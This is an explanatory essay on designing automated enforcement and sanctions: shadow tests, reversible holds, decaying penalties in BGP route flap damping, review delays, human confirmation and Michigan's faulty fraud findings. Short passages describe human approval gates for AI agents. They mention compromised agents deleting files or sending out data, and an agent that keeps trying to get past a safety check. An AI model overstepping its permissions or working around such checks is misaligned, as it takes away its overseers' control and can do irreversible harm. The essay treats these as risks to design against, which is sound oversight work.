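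### Trying a rule before enforcing it

Operators can find some of a rule's faults before it harms anyone by running a shadow test, in which the rule runs on live data and the system records whom it would sanction, but nobody loses access. Envoy lets operators set the probability that a server will be ejected after failing a given test. At 0%, the software detects failures without acting on them. Three of these probabilities are 0% by default, including one for servers that fail a large percentage of requests.

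Reviewers then check a random sample of the flags. If they check 300 and find no innocent accounts, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the flags are wrong. A rule with a 1% error rate would pass this check only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

A shadow test checks what a system flags, but not the sanction that follows. Discord's bug was in the sanction, so a shadow test of its image matching would probably have missed it.

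Staged release can catch such errors. The operator enforces the rule on a small share of accounts, checks the results and gradually increases the share. If a faulty rule would ban 10,000 innocent people a day, enforcing it on 1% of accounts would limit the first day's harm to about 100 people. Envoy's probability setting also allows this gradual increase.

Staged release also shows how people respond to a sanction, which a shadow test cannot. Wilson and colleagues tested a new Instagram warning that blocked further web requests from a suspected bot until the account acknowledged the warning. They compared about 804,000 accounts that could receive the warning with a similar number that could not. Over two weeks, the warning reduced scraping by 15% without a significant change in the time people spent on the service.

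Meta then enlarged the test. A month later, the system assigned the warning in only 4% of cases, down from 13%, because some scrapers had learned to get past it and resumed scraping almost immediately. A small early trial can therefore overestimate how well a sanction will work once abusers have had time to study it.

### When the attack is real

A real mass compromise can produce the same surge of flags as a faulty detector. If thieves steal thousands of passwords and use them on the same night, the detector should flag thousands of accounts. A system that stopped all enforcement during every surge would protect the thieves when they were doing the most damage. Someone who knew the threshold for stopping could deliberately set off enough harmless-looking alarms to exceed it.

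In panic mode, Envoy can be set to send traffic to every server, so that some requests may succeed, or to none, to take load off servers that may be collapsing. The better choice depends on whether the service tends to fail completely or to keep handling some requests.

As a middle course, the system can stop imposing severe sanctions automatically, alert people, and place a narrow hold on the flagged accounts. For suspected theft, it might block payments and password changes but let users read their email.

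As in the earlier example of a ban, suppose that leaving an abusive account alone does 100 units of harm and wrongly banning an innocent user does 900. Suppose also that a narrow hold does 10 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 80% of the abuse. The cost for each flagged account is then:

| Response | If the flood is a bug | If it is an attack | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
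| Ban everyone flagged | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Place a narrow hold | 10 | 20 | 15 |

With these figures, the hold is the best choice whenever the probability of an attack is between about 11% and 98%, so the operator doesn't have to determine whether there is an attack before acting.

After a surge in flagged accounts, people can often quickly determine whether a bug or an attack caused it. Almost all the flagged accounts are innocent if the cause was a bug and compromised if it was an attack, so a reviewer who checks 20 at random can usually tell which it was. A surge with both causes, such as a real attack that also triggers a bug, takes more work to sort out.

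The hold must still block what the attacker is trying to do. Blocking payments won't stop a thief who wants to copy private messages. An operator that faces several kinds of theft needs a different hold for each.

### Restrictions that end or can be undone

An interim hold is a limited, reversible restriction, such as the pause in uploads that Discord had intended, that applies only while a case is open.

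A hold can be set to expire unless someone renews it. Envoy ejects a server for 30 seconds the first time and lets it return sooner if it passes an active health check. Expiry protects innocent people when a review process breaks down. When Discord's system failed to lift users' bans, an end date would have restored their access.

If holds expire before reviewers get to them, abusers regain access too. After a mass hold, the operator can reduce this risk by staggering the end dates and watching how the first released accounts behave. Envoy has a similar option to vary ejection times at random, so that its many copies don't all reconnect to a returning server at once.

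For restrictions that don't expire on their own, the system can prepare the reversal in advance. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates intruders moving through an organisation's network. The AI must write a script to undo each action it proposes and attach it to the case, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before acting, it tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid errors such as quarantining the only working server that translates domain names into addresses.

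Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort the system's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading logs | Nothing further |
| Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | Approval from a second AI agent that checks the reasoning |
| High-stakes or irreversible action | Disconnecting a machine, shutting down part of a network | Approval from a person |

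So the system may take only reversible steps on its own. But the architecture, as described, also requires a person to approve every change to infrastructure. The two rules are consistent only if quarantining an inbox doesn't count as such a change.

The tiers depend on whether an action's effects can be undone, as well as the action itself. An analyst can reconnect a machine in moments, but the work it should have done in the meantime may be lost. Vallabhaneni and colleagues therefore have good reason to put disconnection in the top tier. The same applies to accounts, because lifting a hold doesn't recover a sale or job application the user missed.

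Their experiments provide little evidence about the safeguards. On eight days of held-out network records, the system detected 87% of the malicious events, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But they trained it to choose only among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, and they report no test of the undo scripts or the simulated network. They also require each new version to detect a minimum share of attacks, but a version that flagged everybody would pass that test.

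Undo scripts can be dangerous if the situation has changed since the system wrote them. The AWS outage began with a similar problem. According to AWS, a delayed process applied an old set of network addresses over a newer one, because it had checked only at the start that its version was current. A clean-up process then deleted the old set, which left a major database service with no addresses. An undo script should check the current state immediately before making any change.

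The outage also shows the value of reversible actions. Load balancers had only taken equipment out of service, so it was available again once engineers switched off failover at 9:36. But the failed health checks had also caused the termination of machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS had trouble launching replacements, and Lambda didn't have enough capacity again until 11:27.

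### Between allowing and blocking

Meta's experiments are the best evidence on whether milder sanctions let more abuse through. Wilson and colleagues call an action "soft" if it makes abuse harder without completely blocking the user. On Instagram, their system could require a text-message code, show a warning or a CAPTCHA, or end only the session that looked automated. It could also temporarily disable the account.

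This system reduced scraping on Instagram by 59% compared with a crude rule that disabled an account if any detector's score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. On Facebook, where the existing rule already had a milder option, a recovery process for accounts that might have been hijacked, the reduction was 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to Facebook's better rule and to the greater effort they put into the Instagram version.

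The new system differed from the old rules both in its range of actions and in how it chose among them, so these results can't show how much the soft actions contributed. Two other experiments isolate the effect better, because each added one milder action to an otherwise unchanged system. In one, the Instagram warning initially reduced scraping by 15%. The other, on Facebook, signed suspected accounts out and then allowed them only one active session at a time, which reduced automated requests by 3% without significantly changing the time people spent on Facebook.

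Part of the explanation is the lower threshold for mild sanctions, which lets an operator act on suspicious accounts that it couldn't justify banning.

The detectors that selected accounts for the main experiments had a precision of more than 90%, so up to about 55,000 of the roughly 546,000 accounts in each Instagram group may have been innocent. Days with bug reports rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per thousand accounts under the new system. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but so few people file reports that the test could easily have missed a real increase in wrongful disruption.

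Averages can also hide harm to a particular group. Wilson and colleagues saw signs that their system was too harsh on people using Instagram's mobile website, so they made it take into account the effect on activity there. Over the following week, active days on the mobile site were 68% higher than in the week before the change, and scraping was 12% lower. They made the change for everyone at once, without a control group, so something else may have contributed. They also acknowledge that "power users", whose heavy but legitimate activity looks automated, are too few to affect the overall figures. The system could therefore treat all of them badly without the problem appearing in its measurements.

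A mild sanction can become a severe one if it breaks. Instagram sometimes asked suspected bots to upload photos of their face, and a bug left some accounts stuck at that step. People's activity fell, and within two days the system learned from this to stop choosing the check, before engineers had changed any settings. That protected other users, but those already stuck still needed someone to release them.

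### Restricting only what the evidence concerns

Scope is the range of things a sanction prevents someone from doing. AWS keeps the scope narrow when it finds a customer's access key exposed. It attaches a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to the key's user instead of cancelling the key. The policy denies certain actions to limit fraudulent charges, "while not impacting the existing resources". AWS also automatically opens a support case, where the customer can respond.

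A customer posted an earlier version of the policy in *aws exposed keys alerts*, on AWS's question-and-answer site. It denies actions such as creating new accounts and deleting stored files. This would block some of the most damaging things a thief could do, while a customer's program that needed only other permissions could keep running.

This approach depends on AWS predicting what a thief will do, since the key still works for any action the policy doesn't deny. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reported that AWS added about 29 actions to the list of denied actions in October 2024. Until then, a thief with a quarantined key could have taken any of these actions that the key's owner was allowed to take. GitHub permanently revokes exposed tokens, which leaves no such gap but immediately breaks every program that relies on them.

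Google's mistaken suspension of Noah was far broader, because one wrong anti-hijacking flag disabled his entire account. Sharma notes that such a suspension can cut a user off from Gmail, Photos, Drive and every outside service they sign into with Google. Noah said this was a secondary account, so he probably lost less than most people would. His post also reached a Google DeepMind employee, who promised a fix in a reply to another developer who had quoted it.

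When Google suspects hijacking, blocking a single service may not be enough, because a thief inside an account can read its email and use it to reset passwords elsewhere. But Google could end the suspicious session, block changes to passwords and recovery details, and ask for a code, while leaving the account open on devices the owner has used for years. This would protect the account less if the thief had stolen one of those devices.

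Google normally warns people who break its rules on using Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only the service they misused. Someone who deliberately misused Antigravity could therefore keep their email, while Noah, who had done nothing wrong, lost access to everything.

Even a restriction on one service can affect others that depend on it. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising programme for publishers, and YouTube then suspended his channel from the programme that lets creators earn money. He didn't report losing his whole Google account. To keep a payments hold narrow, Google would have to delay only the transfer of money while AdSense and YouTube continued to record his earnings.

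## Delays, decaying penalties and cooldowns

An enforcement system can wait before making a sanction harsher, restoring a sanctioned party, or acting on the same party again, and each wait prevents a different error.

A dwell time, or wait before a harsher sanction, leaves time for weak evidence to be disproved before it does much harm. Kubernetes's five-minute wait before eviction, for example, gives a machine time to recover from a brief loss of connection. When a dwell time ends, the harsher sanction should become possible but not automatic. Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-day limit on reviews triggers it automatically, so a healthy agent can lose its access because reviewers are busy. Some proposals for AI tools combine dwell times with cooldowns that lengthen after each offence.

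A cooldown before restoration prevents the system from releasing a party that is still dangerous. If a thief still knows an account's password, unlocking the account a minute after the last suspicious sign-in achieves little. In RIP, an old protocol for directing network traffic, a router that learns a network has become unreachable ignores any news of its recovery for three minutes by default. Wrongly sanctioned users must also wait out the cooldown, so it should end as soon as a reviewer finds that the sanction was a mistake.

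A cooldown before the system may act again keeps it from making the same mistake about the same party over and over.

### One revert a day

ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, has a cooldown. When it classifies an edit as vandalism, it reverts the page to an earlier version, but it will not revert the same user on the same page more than once a day. The limit appears in *Implement a limit and configuration for same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator among the developers of a similar program.

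Automoderator originally had no limit on how many times it could revert the same user on the same page. It left an edit alone if the edit only undid one of its reverts, but if the user made a slightly different edit, Automoderator could revert that one too, and so on indefinitely. Most wikis allow human editors no more than three successive reverts. In October 2024 the developers added a setting that lets administrators choose how many times Automoderator may revert one user on one page in 24 hours.

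A second flag on nearly the same edit adds almost no evidence, because a program that misjudged the first version will probably misjudge the next. Suppose users restore a wrongly removed edit 80% of the time and the program removes it every time. Each wrong revert leads to 0.8 more on average, so the expected total is five, including the first. Limiting the program to one revert of that edit per day keeps the day's total to one.

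The limit also helps vandals, because a second attempt on the same day gets past the program and a person has to remove it. Salebot, another anti-vandalism program, partly solves this problem. It reverts a user only once per article unless another contributor has since reverted that user there. Unlike the program's own earlier revert, the other contributor's revert is new evidence. Under a similar rule, an account system could repeat a ban that a reviewer had overturned only if it had evidence the reviewer had not seen.

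### Penalties that fade

A fixed wait treats a first offence and a twentieth alike. Counting every offence forever has the opposite fault, since a user with one false flag a year would eventually reach any limit. A decaying penalty avoids both problems. Each event adds a fixed amount to the party's penalty, which then shrinks over time. With exponential decay, it halves over a fixed period, the half-life. If the penalty is P and the half-life is H, then after a time t without new events

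penalty = P × 2^(−t/H)

*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), the original standard for suppressing unstable internet routes, uses exponential decay partly because it takes little computation. Ten minutes of decay followed by five gives the same result as 15 minutes at once, so a system needs to store only the latest penalty and the time it last changed. Old events also keep some influence for a fairly long time.

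A threshold on a decaying penalty limits how often a party can offend. Suppose each event adds 1,000 points. If one event occurs every half-life, the penalty climbs towards 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 + …) but never exceeds it. With four events per half-life, it levels off at about 6,285. A threshold of 2,000 will eventually catch anyone who keeps offending more than once per half-life, but an abuser who knows the settings can stay just below that rate.

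The threshold for sanctioning should be well above the threshold for release. Suppose both were 2,000 and the penalty halved every 15 minutes. A party with a penalty of 2,100 would be free after about one minute, and the next event would put it back under sanction. With a release threshold of 750, it would wait about 22 minutes. If the gap is also larger than the penalty for one event, a single event just after release won't restart the sanction. Here, an event that adds 1,000 would raise the penalty only to 1,750.

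### Route flap damping

The internet's many separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by what path. A route "flaps" when it repeatedly disappears and comes back, for example because of a faulty cable. Every change makes routers elsewhere do extra work, and in the early 1990s the load could crash them. Villamizar and colleagues described how one router's crash could then add to the load on others and crash some of them too.

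In route flap damping, a router keeps a penalty for each route. When the penalty exceeds the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route and stops announcing it to its neighbours. It resumes both once the penalty falls below the reuse threshold. Routers could instead have waited a fixed time before passing on any change, but a wait long enough to stop flapping would also have delayed news about healthy routes.

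In Villamizar and colleagues' sample settings, each withdrawal adds 1 point to a route's penalty, the suppress threshold is 1.25 and the reuse threshold is 0.5. The penalty halves every five minutes while the route is reachable and every 15 minutes while it is not, and no suppression lasts more than 15 minutes after the route becomes stable. The thresholds are only 0.75 apart, less than the penalty for one withdrawal, so a route that disappeared just after release and came back within about four minutes would be suppressed again.

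Router manufacturers chose larger gaps. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, list the defaults of two of them:

| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty when a route disappears | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when it returns | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when its path or another attribute changes | 500 | 500 |
| Suppress threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
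| Half-life | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Maximum suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Suppose a route on a Cisco router with these settings disappears three times, two minutes apart. A penalty shrinks to about 91% of its value in two minutes.

| Event | Penalty just before | Penalty just after |
|---|---|---|
| First disappearance | 0 | 1,000 |
| Second, two minutes later | 912 | 1,912 |
| Third, two minutes later | 1,743 | 2,743 |

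The third event takes the route over the threshold. The time until release is

H × log₂(penalty / reuse threshold) = 15 × log₂(2,743 / 750) ≈ 28 minutes

Four minutes of trouble leads to 28 minutes of suppression, and any further flap during that time extends it. The wait grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so doubling the penalty adds only one half-life, or 15 minutes.

In the original design, Villamizar and colleagues suggested suppressing a route less readily when the router had no other way to reach the destination, since a mistake would cut off the destination completely. They also advised operators to clear penalties by hand when another operator credibly assured them that it had fixed the fault.

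### One change counted as many

Route flap damping treats a route with many updates as unstable and suppresses it. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that a single real change could produce enough updates to suppress a healthy route for up to an hour.

They illustrated the problem with five routers, each connected to the other four. Router 1 provides the route to a destination, and an outside router, X, can reach that destination only through router 5. When router 1 withdraws its route, router 5 still has outdated reports that its other neighbours can reach the destination. It tries several of these paths in turn, announcing each one to X, before it finds that none works.

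X receives three announcements of a new path and then a withdrawal. With Cisco's settings, these add 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500 points, or slightly less after decay. The total exceeds the suppress threshold of 2,000, although the route has disappeared only once. The total then takes about 25 minutes to fall to 750. If router 1 repairs the fault and announces the route again in the meantime, X ignores the announcement and stays cut off.

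In simulations of larger, fully connected groups of routers, the delay after a repair reached the maximum of about an hour with damping, compared with less than 30 seconds without it. In a simulation of part of a real network, damping suppressed the healthy route in 11 of 50 runs. Halving the penalty for a path change prevented this in all 50 runs, but in the fully connected groups it only shortened the delay and raised the number of routers needed to cause it.

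Mao and colleagues also searched two public collections of BGP messages for series of at least four announcements with increasingly long paths, followed by a withdrawal. One day's records contained 8,533 such series in the first collection and 6,828 in the second. Each series could have led a router to suppress the route, but the records do not show how often any router did.

One proposed fix was to attach a note to each announcement showing whether the sender preferred the new path to the previous one. A router could then ignore a run of steadily worse paths, which usually follows a single withdrawal, and penalise a route that switched back and forth. In simulations this removed the wrongful suppression, and the router needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a route that really was unstable.

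Account systems that add up signals can penalise one event several times. A user who travels abroad may sign in from a new country on a borrowed laptop and mistype the password. If each of these signals adds to the penalty, one trip counts as three offences. The system should group signals that probably have one cause and penalise the group once.

### Switched off, then made less strict

In 2006 the routing group of RIPE, a forum for network operators, advised its members not to use damping. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, cited measurements in which one withdrawal had produced 41 BGP events a few networks away. They also noted that routers had become much more powerful, so flapping did less harm than in the 1990s. In terms of the earlier rule for choosing a threshold, a miss had become less harmful, while a wrong sanction still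 did a lot of harm. Neither operators nor manufacturers had shown interest in adopting the changes that Mao and colleagues proposed.

The group reversed its advice seven years later. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of all updates, and 0.01% caused 10%. Damping could therefore remove a useful share of the load while affecting very few routes. The paper advised operators to set the suppress threshold to at least 6,000.

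The following year, Pelsser and colleagues recommended the same minimum in an internet standard, RFC 7196, and at least 12,000 for cautious operators. They used a week of measurements from 2010:

| Suppress threshold | Prefixes damped | Share of all prefixes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.42% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
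| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

At a threshold of 12,000, damping 720 prefixes removes 11% of the updates. Lowering the threshold from 6,000 to 2,000 removes another 28% of all updates but suppresses almost 39,000 more prefixes. Bush and colleagues give somewhat higher shares from the same research, such as 0.63% of prefixes at 12,000, but the pattern is the same. Neither table shows how many of the damped prefixes were healthy, so the case for the higher thresholds depends on the reasonable assumption that the prefixes with the highest penalties are rarely healthy.

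Raising only the suppress threshold makes sanctions rarer but longer, because the penalty has further to fall before it reaches the reuse threshold. With the default half-life and reuse threshold, the shortest possible suppression is about 21 minutes at a suppress threshold of 2,000 and 45 minutes at 6,000.

With a threshold of 12,000, damping might never happen. To keep suppression within 60 minutes, a router has to cap the penalty at 750 × 2^(60/15), which is exactly 12,000, so the penalty can never exceed the threshold. Pelsser and colleagues required manufacturers to raise the built-in maximum penalty to at least 50,000, but an operator who uses this threshold may also need to allow longer suppression. A penalty of 50,000 would take about 91 minutes to fall to 750.

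Even these settings would not prevent every mistake. If the 41 events that Smith and Panigl mentioned were all path changes and arrived close together, they would add about 20,000 points, well above the cautious threshold. With higher thresholds, damping wrongly suppresses fewer routes, but it still counts one change many times.

Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to keep the default threshold to avoid disrupting existing networks, even though they considered it much too strict. Extreme Networks' *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening*, a manual page, still lists a threshold of 2,000. Cisco routers have damping switched off by default, according to *BGPeek-a-Boo* (2021), a paper on tracing the origin of network attacks. An operator who switches it on without changing the threshold gets the setting that caused the original trouble. The standard also allows for a test mode, which is in effect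 a shadow test of new settings.

### When waiting pays

Delaying a sanction protects innocent people but gives guilty ones more time to do harm. Suppose an operator can ban a flagged account now or wait t hours while reviewers look for mistakes. As before, p is the probability that the account is guilty and F is the harm from a wrong sanction. Let c(t) be the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear by time t, and h the harm per hour from a guilty account left active.

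Waiting saves F whenever the account is innocent and reviewers clear it in time, which is worth (1 − p) × F × c(t) on average. It costs h × t if the account is guilty, or p × h × t on average. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × F × c(t) > p × h × t

If p = 0.6, F = 1,000, the wait is 24 hours and c = 0.7, the left side is 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.7 = 280 and the right side is 0.6 × 24 × h = 14.4 × h. Waiting is better if h is below about 19.4 units an hour.

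This limit depends heavily on how reliable the flags are. Waiting is worthwhile only if h is below about 1.5 when the probability of guilt is 95%, but the limit rises to about 307 when the probability is 8.7%, the precision in the earlier example of a million accounts. Waiting also strengthens the evidence against the accounts that remain flagged. If reviewers clear 70% of the innocent accounts and none of the guilty ones, the probability of guilt among the rest rises from 60% to about 83%.

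A wait that is better than an immediate ban is not necessarily the best wait. Reviewers usually clear the easy cases first, so each extra hour helps fewer people. Suppose they clear 70% of the remaining innocent accounts each day, and a guilty account does 10 units of harm an hour:

| Wait | Innocent accounts cleared | Harm to innocent avoided | Abuse let through | Net gain per flagged account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
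| 6 hours | 26% | 104 | 36 | 68 |
| 12 hours | 45% | 181 | 72 | 109 |
| 24 hours | 70% | 280 | 144 | 136 |
| 48 hours | 91% | 364 | 288 | 76 |
| 72 hours | 97% | 389 | 432 | −43 |

A one-day wait is about the best choice here, and a three-day wait is worse than none. If h rose to 19.4, a full day would do as much harm as good, but a wait of about 11 hours would still help. If h rose above about 33, a wait of any length would do more harm than good.

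If nobody reviews the case during the delay and the user doesn't know about it, c(t) stays at zero and the delay helps only abusers. Notifying the user, as legal notice periods require, lets an innocent user supply evidence but also warns an abuser.

An interim hold changes the sum by limiting what a guilty party can do during the wait. Let e be the share of the abuse that the hold prevents, and g the harm it does to an innocent user each hour. Waiting with a hold is better than an immediate ban when

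(1 − p) × (F × c(t) − g × t) > p × h × (1 − e) × t

This counts every innocent user as restricted for the whole wait, which slightly overstates the harm because reviewers release some of them early. If the hold prevents 80% of the abuse and does 5 units of harm an hour to an innocent user, the left side falls from 280 to 232, but the right side falls from 14.4 × h to 2.88 × h. Waiting is now worthwhile as long as h is below about 81, roughly four times the previous limit. The hold has to be mild, however, because at 29 units an hour, a day's restriction would do about as much harm to innocent users as reviewers could prevent by clearing them.

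### When the damage takes minutes

The main objection to waiting is that compromised AI agents and thieves with stolen credentials can do their damage in minutes. An agent can delete files or send out data much faster than a reviewer can open the case.

The objection holds for a plain delay. Suppose a thief does 500 units of damage in the first ten minutes and nothing afterwards. With p = 0.6, a day's wait lets through 300 units of damage on average, more than the 280 it saves. Shortening the wait to ten minutes makes the result worse, because by then the thief has already finished and reviewers have cleared almost nobody.

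To limit damage during the wait, the system can end the suspicious session or block the dangerous actions at once, then wait before it closes the account or deletes anything. In the same example, an immediate hold that prevents 80% of the damage lets through 60 units on average. Inconvenience to innocent users adds 48, for a total of 108, well below the 280 that the wait saves. AWS takes the same approach when it quarantines exposed keys.

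This reply fails when the hold lets through too much of a very serious attack. To justify waiting a day, a hold has to stop only about a quarter of the damage if the attack would do 500 units, but more than 92% if it would do 5,000. A hold can easily miss some dangerous actions, as AWS's quarantine policy did before October 2024. When a single missed action could be disastrous, cutting off all access immediately may be better.

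In other cases there is no mild way to contain the threat. If an agent controls a factory process, stopping it for ten minutes may do most of the harm that a permanent shutdown would. GitHub's service cannot suspend an exposed token for an hour while the owner responds. Operators of such systems cannot separate containment from punishment until they have a way to pause access or a backup that can take over.

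A thief may also have copied everything of value before the detector reacts. Neither a hold nor a ban can recover the data, so the speed of the attack doesn't justify rushing a ban.

Fast containment can itself cause a disaster if it spreads widely. Route flap damping suppressed routes only temporarily and restored them automatically, yet operators concluded that it did more harm than the flapping. Suppressing a route mattered little if the network had another path, but otherwise it caused an outage. The system therefore still needs a cap on how many parties it can contain at once.

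Holds also become punishments when reviewers fall behind. At 5 units an hour, a hold does 1,000 units of harm to an innocent user in 200 hours, or just over eight days, which is as much as the ban it was supposed to prevent would have done.

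## Human confirmation of severe sanctions

Holds and delays help innocent users only if someone examines their cases in the meantime. Under a human confirmation rule, specified severe sanctions take effect only after a person approves them.

Reviewers' time is limited, so an operator has to choose which sanctions to send them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" for actions that AI agents propose. Fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

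An enforcement system can sort its sanctions in the same way. A person should confirm a permanent deletion before it takes effect, because an appeal can't restore the data. A person should also confirm sanctions with a wide scope, such as disabling every service a user signs in to with one account, or banning thousands of accounts in one batch. Severe sanctions need the same confirmation if they rest on weak evidence, such as a link to another banned account.

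Review causes some harm, because reviewers clear some abusers by mistake. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful ban does 900 units of harm and a missed abuser does 100, and that a reviewer confirms 90% of the bans on guilty users and 5% of those on innocent ones. If 95% of the accounts a system flags for a ban are guilty, review prevents about 43 units of harm per flagged account and causes about 10. If 99% are guilty, review causes slightly more harm than it prevents, even before counting the reviewer's pay. For a mild sanction, such as a request for a text-message code that does 2 units of harm to an innocent user, review could prevent at most 2 units per account.

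### What a reviewer adds

The detector in the earlier example flagged 950 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. A reviewer who confirms 90% of the abusive accounts and 5% of the innocent ones would ban 855 abusive accounts and about 500 innocent ones, raising precision from 8.7% to about 63%. A reviewer who mostly follows the detector, confirming 95% of the abusive accounts and 80% of the innocent ones, would ban about 903 abusive accounts and 7,992 innocent ones, raising precision only to about 10%.

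The general rule uses odds, here the number of guilty accounts for each innocent one:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of guilty confirmed / share of innocent confirmed)

The odds before review are 950 / 9,990, or about 0.095. The first reviewer multiplies them by 90 / 5 = 18 and the second by 95 / 80, or about 1.2. A reviewer who confirmed 95% of both groups would leave the odds unchanged, even after looking at every case.

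Even the better reviewer falls short of the 90% certainty that a ban requires given these harms. To reach it alone, a reviewer who confirmed bans for 90% of the guilty could confirm them for no more than about 1% of the innocent.

The 5% error rate must also hold for the innocent accounts that the detector flagged. These are harder to judge than innocent accounts in general because they look guilty in at least the ways the detector measures. A reviewer who sees only the same measurements will probably misjudge many of them, so the gain depends on the reviewer having an independent way to tell guilty from innocent.

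### If nobody answers in time

An operator has to decide in advance what happens to flags that no reviewer reaches, because banning the flagged users by default would undo nearly all the benefit of review. Suppose reviewers with the better error rates check 40% of the flags before a deadline. If the system bans everyone in the remaining 60%, it will ban 912 abusers and about 6,194 innocent users, a precision of about 13%.

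If the unreviewed cases lapse instead, precision stays at 63%, but about 64% of the abusers escape a ban. An abuser who knew the deadline could also try to keep reviewers busy until it passed. The system should therefore pass the case to a second reviewer before the deadline and keep a narrow hold in place. If nobody responds even then, the severe sanction should lapse.

Some restrictions are mild enough to take effect without human confirmation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic check that blocks risky actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system stops the agent and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available to ask, it ends the run. The user may lose some work but can start again, whereas an agent that keeps trying to get past the check may do irreversible damage.

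### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's records allow a rare comparison between sanctions that a computer imposed alone and ones in which people took part. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

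The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

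Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of cases without it. But the agency did not choose cases for investigators at random, and those cases may have been stronger from the start. In most reversals, the agency decided that the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

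The 44% needs explaining because an investigator was supposed to have looked at those cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency on cases with some staff involvement, partly explains it. The agency reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454 cases it reviewed that year. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

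Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging the earnings over the quarter gives $500 for every week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming. Even a careful examiner who relied on the average would repeat the mistake. Reversals for all other reasons came to only about 13% of the cases.

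Court records show that human involvement sometimes amounted to little. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees", or fixed rules, that MiDAS used. Those rules treated failure to answer a questionnaire within 10 or 14 days as fraud. An examiner opened a case against one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, who didn't respond to a questionnaire posted to her online account and said she hadn't known about it. The agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

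The agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the file labeled the steps "batch", which was used for automatic changes, and they had happened within seconds of each other, outside business hours. An operator that counts such a case as reviewed cannot learn from its records whether review works.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the state to have examiners review the program's recommendations. It also proposed requiring examiners to get a manager's approval only when they disagreed with a recommendation, so accepting the recommendation would have been the quickest way to finish a case.

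Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### Whether overseers correct or copy

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Later experiments support part of this conclusion, but several studies of experienced staff provide evidence against it.

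Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as it would have under CSG's proposal.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some believed a colleague had given the grade, and others believed an AI system had. The supposed grader made little difference when the grade was too generous, but when it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI were significantly less likely to correct it. Teachers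 who felt confident with technology were among the least likely to object. This matters for enforcement because a wrongful sanction also errs on the harsh side.

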